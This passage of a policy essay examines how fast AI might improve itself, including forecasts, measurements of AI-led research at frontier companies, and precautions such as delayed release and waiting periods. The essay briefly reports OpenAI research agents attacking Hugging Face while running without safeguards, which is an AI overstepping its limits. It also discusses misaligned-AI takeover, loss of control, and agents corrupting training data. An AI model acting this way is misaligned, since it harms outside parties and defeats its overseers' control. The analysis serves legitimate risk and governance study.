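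*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an earlier survey in the same Forecasting Research Institute series, was meant to explore whether AI could cause an explosion in its own capabilities. Its main results covered coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centers, but not where the risk would lie.

Beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive are also only weakly related to beliefs about risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of AI safety leaders estimated both. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so one belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. People who expected it by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later toward spending less. This difference in priorities concerns when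 takeoff starts, and it doesn't show whether people consider internal or external deployment riskier, because a takeover could begin inside or outside a company.

### Six positions compared

Published arguments give a rough idea of how the beliefs fit together. The table covers six positions described in earlier sections.

| Position | Speed | Source of improvement | Where the main risk lies | How bad it could be |
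|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Probably fast, but could stall | AI doing AI research | Inside the company | Takeover and extinction |
| Apollo Research | Could be fast, but need not be | AI doing AI research | Inside the company | Loss of control or extreme concentration of power |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual; no sudden jump needed | Steady progress and wide adoption | Economy, culture and state | Permanent loss of human influence, perhaps extinction |
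| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | New methods, then products and adoption | Where people use AI | Serious harm, but probably not existential |
| Erdil and Barnett | Gradual; software explosion unlikely | Broad automation and more computing | Effects across the economy; no ranking of catastrophic risks | No estimate in their argument |
| Patel | Possibly fast after continual learning | AI learning from its jobs | Depends on wide deployment; no ranking of catastrophic risks | No overall estimate |

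The AI Futures Project, Kulveit and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor fit the expected pattern. The AI Futures Project has become more confident that a fast takeoff will happen soon. It says in the title of its November 2026 update, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looks likely after all.

Apollo Research's work fits the pattern only partly. The intelligence explosion in Stix and colleagues' second scenario fits, but Pistillo and colleagues think handing research over to AI would be dangerous even without one. Patel's scenario is a clearer exception, because its fast takeoff would depend on customers. Erdil and Barnett expect AI's effects to spread through the economy, as the pattern would suggest, but their argument is about economic value rather than risk. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and Epoch AI contrasts his view with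 that of Lifland of the AI Futures Project, so the two also disagree about when takeoff will start.

Views on takeoff speed predict views on the severity of the risk even less well. Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual change, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two groups disagree about whether it threatens humanity.

Six positions also can't show how common each combination of beliefs is. People who write about AI risk usually focus on the danger they think others neglect, which can make them seem less worried about the rest. For instance, Douglas and Krueger worked on the interviews about automated AI research and also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but someone who read only one of these wouldn't learn from it that they take both dangers seriously.

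The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development as separate variables in its scenarios. The scenarios therefore allow for fast progress spread across many developers.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Some people may think the danger lies inside AI companies because they expect alignment to be very hard. Shlegeris understands Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would fail to align superintelligence even if it could pause for ten years and use human-level AI to work on the problem. Another researcher in the same discussion thought Yudkowsky would still expect failure in that case, but would see noticeably better odds of success. Shlegeris himself disagrees with the view he attributes to Yudkowsky. Someone who holds that view would find little reassurance in a slow takeoff, because companies would still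 be building systems that nobody could control.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy could expect a fast takeoff and still worry more about gradual disempowerment after release. Beliefs about alignment could therefore explain part of the pattern. In the 2023 discussions, the questions most likely to change people's minds tended to be about alignment for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power for the skeptics.

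Where people work could also produce a correlation between two otherwise unrelated beliefs. In a hypothetical survey of 50 company researchers and 50 academics, 80% of the company researchers expect a fast takeoff and 80% think internal deployment is riskier, but knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to the other. Among the academics, both figures are 20%, and the answers are again unrelated.

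| Expected takeoff | Company researchers who fear internal deployment more | Academics who fear internal deployment more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Slow | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In a survey of all 100 people, those who expected a fast takeoff would be about twice as likely to fear internal deployment more than external deployment, but where each person works would account for the whole difference.

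Some evidence suggests that workplaces and peers influence people's views. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their companies' leaders encouraged discussions of AI improving itself. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk.

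But people outside AI companies are also concerned about fast progress. Chan and colleagues include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected human-level AI within a few years and superintelligence soon afterward. More than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable.

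People might also choose a view of takeoff that fits a worry they already have. Someone who has long distrusted powerful technology companies may find a secret intelligence explosion easy to believe, and someone who studies unemployment may pay more attention to gradual automation. In the 2023 discussions, the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. These starting points could influence beliefs about both the speed of takeoff and where the risk lies.

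New evidence may not distinguish between these explanations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that people who disagree about automated AI research also make different assumptions about how such research works, so they can interpret the same data differently. The people in the 2023 discussions changed their estimates very little, even though the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

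A better test would ask each person to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from internal and from external deployment, once assuming a fast takeoff and once assuming a slow one. If beliefs about takeoff drive the disagreement, people who normally disagree should give similar answers when they assume the same takeoff speed. If company researchers still feared internal deployment more than academics did in both cases, something else would have to explain the difference.

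## What current measurements say about the speed of takeoff

Inside leading AI companies, agents do a fast-growing share of the research, and at least one company seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did until late 2025. Across the US economy, workers produce only about 2% more per hour than they did a year ago. Most of these figures don't measure the speed of takeoff, so it would be premature to conclude from them that a fast takeoff has begun or that AI is spreading as slowly as electricity did.

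### How much of the research AI does

Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from more than 80% in May. This share can't rise much further, however much the models improve.

Anthropic also rates its R&D on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It puts more than 90% of the work at or above the level "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks under close direction while people make the decisions and combine the results. At the higher level "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 (Chan and colleagues start from 1% in March) to 26% in August. People therefore still closely direct nearly two-thirds of the work.

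In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. In OpenAI's research organization, the number of agent workdays per human workday rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 in November, an increase of more than 80%.

### Why activity is not acceleration

An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to these totals as one that finds a better training method. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such metrics measure the quantity of work more than its quality, and that agents work so fast and in such large numbers that any ratio of agent work to human work will look inflated. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. One person would need roughly 4,000 years to read that much text, but the agents could have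 produced as much without solving the problem.

Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by less than the gain itself, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and share a limited supply of chips. Estimates differ on how much less. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold gain would probably be enough, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies a gain of about eightfold would be needed.

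A simple formula makes these estimates easier to compare:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in researchers' work)^w

If w were 1, researchers who worked twice as fast would make progress twice as fast. The estimates imply much lower values.

| Source of estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Implied w | Effect on progress of a fourfold researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
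| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The fourfold figure is doubtful because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

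### METR's estimate of the pace

METR tried to measure progress directly by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

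The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

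METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has increased from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share would mean AI raised it to about 1.7 times its old level. If the true increase is only to 1.4, AI would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

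Redwood's conversion implies that researchers would have to work about 3.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. Anthropic's own conversion implies that they would have to work about 17 times as fast, far more than the survey found. Unless researchers' productivity has risen sharply since then, either Anthropic's conversion was too pessimistic or METR's figure overstates how much AI has sped up overall progress.

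It could overstate this because the benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks with clear answers, which AI is especially good at. METR often measures ability by a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's usual tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Time horizons could therefore be 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on an AI company's ordinary work. However, Redwood doesn't see the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work growing quickly, which suggests that AI is also getting better at the ordinary work.

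METR has trouble keeping its tests hard enough, too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### How far AI is from doing everything

According to the website Globaia, which summarizes METR's findings, the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic said in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

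Epoch AI staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a bad sign for companies that want AI to review AI research.

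This is good evidence against the idea that AI research is almost fully automated. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because a model that does worse work than an employee can still save the employee a lot of time. Epoch also tested publicly available models, and its research on AI trends differs from the work of training a new model. Companies might automate that work sooner, since they can measure whether a training method improves a model's scores.

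### The wider economy

US output per hour of work in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

In software, a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade customers to use it.

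The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for young people could explain part of the pattern in all three countries.

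Consumers have adopted some AI products very quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. Diffusion through the economy could still be slow, because a person can open an account in minutes but a hospital or factory may need years to reorganize its work around AI.

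Official statistics also arrive late. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February that British and American employment statistics showed little sign of AI, but quoted a warning that such figures describe the economy as it was some months earlier. Much of the improvement in coding agents was too recent to appear in them.

### Why slow productivity growth fits both views

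Productivity growth should be modest at this stage whether takeoff is slow or fast. It would be modest in a slow takeoff because firms take years to learn how to use a new technology, and in a fast one because AI would transform the work of a few thousand people at AI companies before anyone else's.

If AI made 10,000 AI researchers ten times as productive overnight, it would be like adding 90,000 researchers. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so even if each researcher produced ten times as much economic value as the average worker, national output would rise by only about 0.6%. Statisticians could easily miss this in a year when productivity grew by 2%, and most of the benefit would be better AI models that had not yet reached anyone outside the AI companies.

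Productivity growth of 2.1% should therefore barely change anyone's view of takeoff speed. For instance, someone might think that growth this low had a 90% chance in 2026 if takeoff is slow and an 85% chance if it is fast. If they started out thinking the two were equally likely, the figure would raise their probability of a slow takeoff from 50% to about 51%.

Productivity growth could become much better evidence about takeoff speed. If it rose well above its usual range while people still led most AI research, that would support Christiano's prediction that weaker AI will transform the economy before stronger AI arrives. Low growth will be weak evidence until AI has been good enough for long enough that firms should have learned to use it.

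### How one group's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts often enough to show how one group responded to new evidence. The forecasts mainly predict when AI will reach certain milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows its development. These milestones include an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace its human researchers as well.

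| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder by late 2029 | Automated Coder by mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder by mid-2028 | Moved earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

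The dates up to August are medians, meaning that the forecaster gave even odds of reaching the milestone by then.

The AI Futures Project had initially moved its forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later, when it replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. The change came more from better modeling of how AI speeds up research than from new evidence about AI. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or later. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

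*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

In August, the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where AI could replace all the programmers. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

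log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. If the current uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the same calculation would give September 2027. If it were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the answer would be spring 2030. Much of the uncertainty in the forecast thus comes from not knowing how useful AI is now.

The August model also accounted for the time it takes to train a new AI model before a company benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast. The update therefore moved the predicted start of takeoff slightly earlier but made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

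METR's report changed the forecasts far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027.

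Lifland and colleagues checked this with simpler methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much R&D is led by AI gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. If it does, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, at most a year would separate the two, so they consider a fast takeoff quite likely.

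The simpler methods are less independent than they look. Several rely on figures from Anthropic, and the largest influence on the new forecasts was a METR report from which Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. A true speed-up of 1.3 times would have surprised the group much less than one of 1.7 times. The group also hasn't settled on why its earlier model was wrong, so the new forecasts may repeat some of the same mistakes.

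Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now thinks very rapid progress could begin soon and that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Patel, who stressed how much AI still had to learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they too were responding to METR's report. Mowshowitz also notes that many skeptics remain.

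### What would tell the two apart

Researchers can measure how long it takes companies to halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In a software-driven takeoff, that time should keep shrinking even if a company gets no more chips. METR found that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is consistent with such a takeoff but also with a temporary speed-up. Progress can accelerate as AI takes over more of the work even if returns to research effort are too low to sustain an explosion, but that acceleration would stop once AI did all of it.

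The clearest test therefore comes after full automation. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every six weeks by then. If the loop fades or holds steady, the next doublings will take at least six weeks each. If each takes 76% as long as the last, as in the calculation from Chan and colleagues' figures, the next three will take about two and a half months in total. By the time anyone could be confident that progress was still accelerating, the company's software would be eight times as efficient as it was at the start of those three doublings.

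The research loop could stall if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a compute shortage that eventually capped progress at five or thirty times today's pace might be hard to notice while progress is only at twice the old pace.

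Companies could provide better evidence now. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking compute allocation, AI's share of R&D and the oversight of agents. If a company gave its agents more time to do research but no more compute for experiments, and progress still accelerated, this would be strong evidence that labor can replace compute. If its agents increasingly waited for experiments to run, this would be evidence that it can't.

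**A widening internal-public gap.** In a fast takeoff, a company's internal models should pull further ahead of public ones even if it releases each model as promptly as before. An evaluator could check this by running the same tests, especially of AI research ability, on the best internal and best public models every month. The gap could also widen if a company held a model back for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cyber abilities. Growth in the gap would therefore be stronger evidence of a fast takeoff if the release lag stayed the same.

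METR has come closest to making this comparison. It saw benchmark scores for some of Anthropic's unreleased models, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models. For now, the company's employees would probably see the gap widening before anyone outside could measure it.

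## Where to put precautions when the speed is unknown

Governments and companies have to choose precautions before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be. The less likely speed may account for most of the risk, so it can be a mistake to guard mainly against the dangers of the more likely one. For example, someone who expects a slow takeoff might focus on precautions in the wider economy, even though most of the risk could come from a fast takeoff.

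### Weighing the two takeoffs

Let p be the chance that takeoff is fast. Let F be the chance of catastrophe if it is fast, and S the chance if it is slow. Finally, let f be the internal share of the risk in a fast takeoff, and s the internal share in a slow one. Then

internal share of all risk = [p F f + (1 − p) S s] / [p F + (1 − p) S]

The denominator is the total chance of catastrophe, and the numerator is the part that comes from internal deployment.

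Most of the risk can come from internal deployment even if takeoff will probably be slow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, with 80% of that risk internal. A slow takeoff has a 70% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, with 25% of that risk internal. The fast takeoff then contributes 6 percentage points of risk (0.3 × 0.2) and the slow one 3.5 (0.7 × 0.05). Internal deployment accounts for 4.8 of the 6 points and about 0.9 of the 3.5, which makes 5.7 out of 9.5, or about 60%.

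If S is 20% instead of 5%, the slow takeoff contributes 14 points, and the internal share falls to about 42%. The internal and external shares are equal when S is about 10%.

With S at 5%, raising the chance of a fast takeoff, p, from 30% to 60% increases the internal share only from 60% to 72%. Two people could therefore disagree about p and still reach the same answer. But a disagreement about how dangerous a slow takeoff would be, like the one between Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor, could reverse that answer.

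The larger risk may also be harder to prevent. In the original example, precautions that removed 10% of the internal risk would lower it by 0.6 points, while precautions that removed 40% of the external risk would lower it by 1.5 points.

Some precautions change p, the chance of a fast takeoff. If a policy cut p from 30% to 20% and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall from 9.5% to 8%.

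### Delaying public release

A company can test a finished model and withhold it from the public until it seems safe. If takeoff is slow, this gives defenders time to prepare, and the public gets much the same technology a few months later. But the delay could make things worse if takeoff is fast. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

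In the two-step takeover, the decisive events happen before release, so holding the model back doesn't prevent them. It does widen the gap between internal and public models, which leaves outsiders less able to notice or respond. Safety researchers have to study weaker models, and people who want AI to help them understand events or negotiate agreements get weaker help. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of release, partly because the public learns how capable AI has become through widespread use.

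Laws can have the same effect by accident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with risk assessments before releasing a frontier model. The author also worries about proposals to make companies liable for substantial harm, because a model that stays inside the company rarely harms anyone directly. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that American and European rules focus mainly on systems that outsiders use. They identified several gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight, including ambiguity about which systems the rules cover.

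Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying release lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in a slow takeoff and raises it by 2 points in a fast one. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%, the delay reduces the overall risk by 0.1 points, but if it is 40%, the delay increases the risk by 0.2 points. Because nobody knows the chance of a fast takeoff, a policy this sensitive to it is a poor choice.

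The best reason to delay public deployment is to prevent misuse, since criminals can't use a model they don't have. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but says the effect over the next one to five years is unclear and that delay probably increases misuse in the long run. When companies release models in small steps, many more defenders learn what is coming.

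A company could instead keep its public models permanently far behind its internal ones, so that defenders with special access always had better AI than attackers. That would cost a lot of revenue and take discipline. If public models suddenly caught up, society would face several steps of progress at once.

The case for delay also depends on the kind of misuse. The author thinks attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, but a company can train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering many defenders. In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same help. This difference favors releasing a model with narrow restrictions over withholding it.

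The author considered Mythos unlikely to cause a global catastrophe and tentatively thought Anthropic should have released it soon after training. Someone who also cares about ordinary cyberattacks could reasonably disagree, because an attack on a hospital is worth preventing even if it poses no threat to humanity.

Release also spreads the ability to do AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest argument for delay. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. Dangerous AI would then arrive sooner, and the leading company would have less time for precautions before rivals caught up. But rivals also need chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If the compute needed for experiments is the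 bottleneck in AI research, access to the leader's model wouldn't let such companies match the leader's pace.

Finally, delaying release could be a step toward delaying development. The author thinks this is very possible, but wants people who support delaying release for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

People at AI companies are now having this argument. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that some people at the two companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against doing this. Others question whether to train new models at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.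 Fears about release have therefore coincided with delays in development, but may not have caused them.

### Making the research wait

A government could delay internal use instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous internal training and use as well as public releases.

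The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If the wait were 90 days for every new generation, a company could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. Each generation could still be a large improvement.

This precaution would set a company back relatively little if takeoff turned out to be slow, because working with the previous model for another three months hardly matters when AI contributes little to research. It would set the company back the most when its newest model was making research much faster, which is when the delay would be most useful.

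It might not delay much, though, because research would continue with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model.

| Policy | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
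| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait as an experiment. Postponing a model's initial training by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

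Lifland would make the wait longer, and would prefer to pause AI R&D altogether while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up most of a three-month lead.

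Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then see each model before it helped build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests a similar order for models that can nearly automate AI R&D.

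Patel expects the gap to widen without such a rule, even if companies don't want to be secretive. Before releasing a model, a company has to build safeguards and products, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and train the model in skills like designing slides, none of which helps with AI research. If each release also threatened more jobs, companies might keep their models private to avoid a political backlash.

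Patel argues that anyone who considers a model too dangerous to release should also consider it too dangerous to build its successor. He reasons that the problems a company has to solve before release are a subset of those it has to solve before trusting the model with AI research. If the company's monitoring can't catch a model helping a stranger make a weapon, it can't be relied on to catch agents corrupting the next model's training data.

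This is convincing if the model is misaligned, but less so if the danger is misuse. A model that did whatever its user asked would be very dangerous if millions of strangers could use it, but much less so if only a few thousand vetted employees could. Patel's rule would keep the company from using such a model in research until it had solved a problem that arises mostly from public access. But an executive planning a coup would need a perfectly obedient model, so restricting it to employees doesn't make it safe.

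Patel also suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it during the wait. But then 90 days of public use would reveal little about how a model behaves as an AI researcher. A model doing research inside a company may also run without the safeguards that customers get, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so customers could use the same model for three months without seeing its worst behavior.

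The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a way to use external deployment to slow the research loop. The government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones, and could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Chips serving customers can't train a new model. But if models learned continually from their work, serving customers would improve them, so the pause would also have to stop that learning.

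### Measures that help at either speed

Better information about AI research is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they supervise research agents, and what has gone wrong. They also suggest that outsiders could evaluate models before internal use or work inside AI companies, and compare this with how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees American nuclear plants. Amodei proposes evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

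These reports would warn governments if the research loop is accelerating, and give them a reason not to impose heavier restrictions if it is fading. Kapoor and colleagues expect slower change in society, but they also want early warning of AI that improves itself.

Companies would have to report more often as progress accelerated. Governments also need powers to act quickly on worrying reports. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favored one.

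The other widely supported measure is to make society better able to cope. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a sudden loss of jobs or of control over AI, better medical defenses against engineered diseases, and AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. They stress that this work must start early, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to build.

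Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan make the fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that restricting access helps for at most a few months because open models soon catch up. AI has no physical bottleneck like the hard-to-obtain enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. A government that relied on restrictions would therefore need more and more of them, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make them all ineffective.

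They would rather pay security experts to report flaws, improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, and help hospitals, schools and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses. As a precedent, they point to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

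Kapoor and Narayanan admit that restricting access may help in the short run. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth, and they recall that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline in the early days of internet attacks. They call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. When they wrote, the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support.

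A few months is a much bigger lead in a fast takeoff. But a hospital would still have only those few months to prepare, so it would depend even more on work it had done beforehand.

A well-defended power grid is harder for criminals, foreign states and escaped AI agents to attack, so this kind of preparation helps against risks from both internal and external deployment. It would do little in the *AI 2027* scenario, where leaders trust the misaligned AI and give it what it needs. It also would not stop gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over their work voluntarily.

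Another limit is that the wider world keeps changing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Testing the models can't reveal all of these risks, because harm also depends on how many people use a model and what they connect it to. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) therefore offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI.

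| Measure | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying public release alone | Widens the internal-public gap | Gives defenders time | Outsiders are less prepared |
| Waiting before using a model in AI research | Slows the loop by weeks or months | Costs little | Rivals that don't wait catch up |
| Releasing a model before using it in AI research | Slows the loop and keeps outsiders informed | Tests models in ordinary use first | More misuse, and rivals learn more |
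| Reporting on AI research | Warns that the loop is accelerating | Shows that heavier rules aren't needed | Secrets leak, or a government favors one company |
| Resilience | Helps if it is ready beforehand | Has time to improve | People may rely on it against threats it can't stop |

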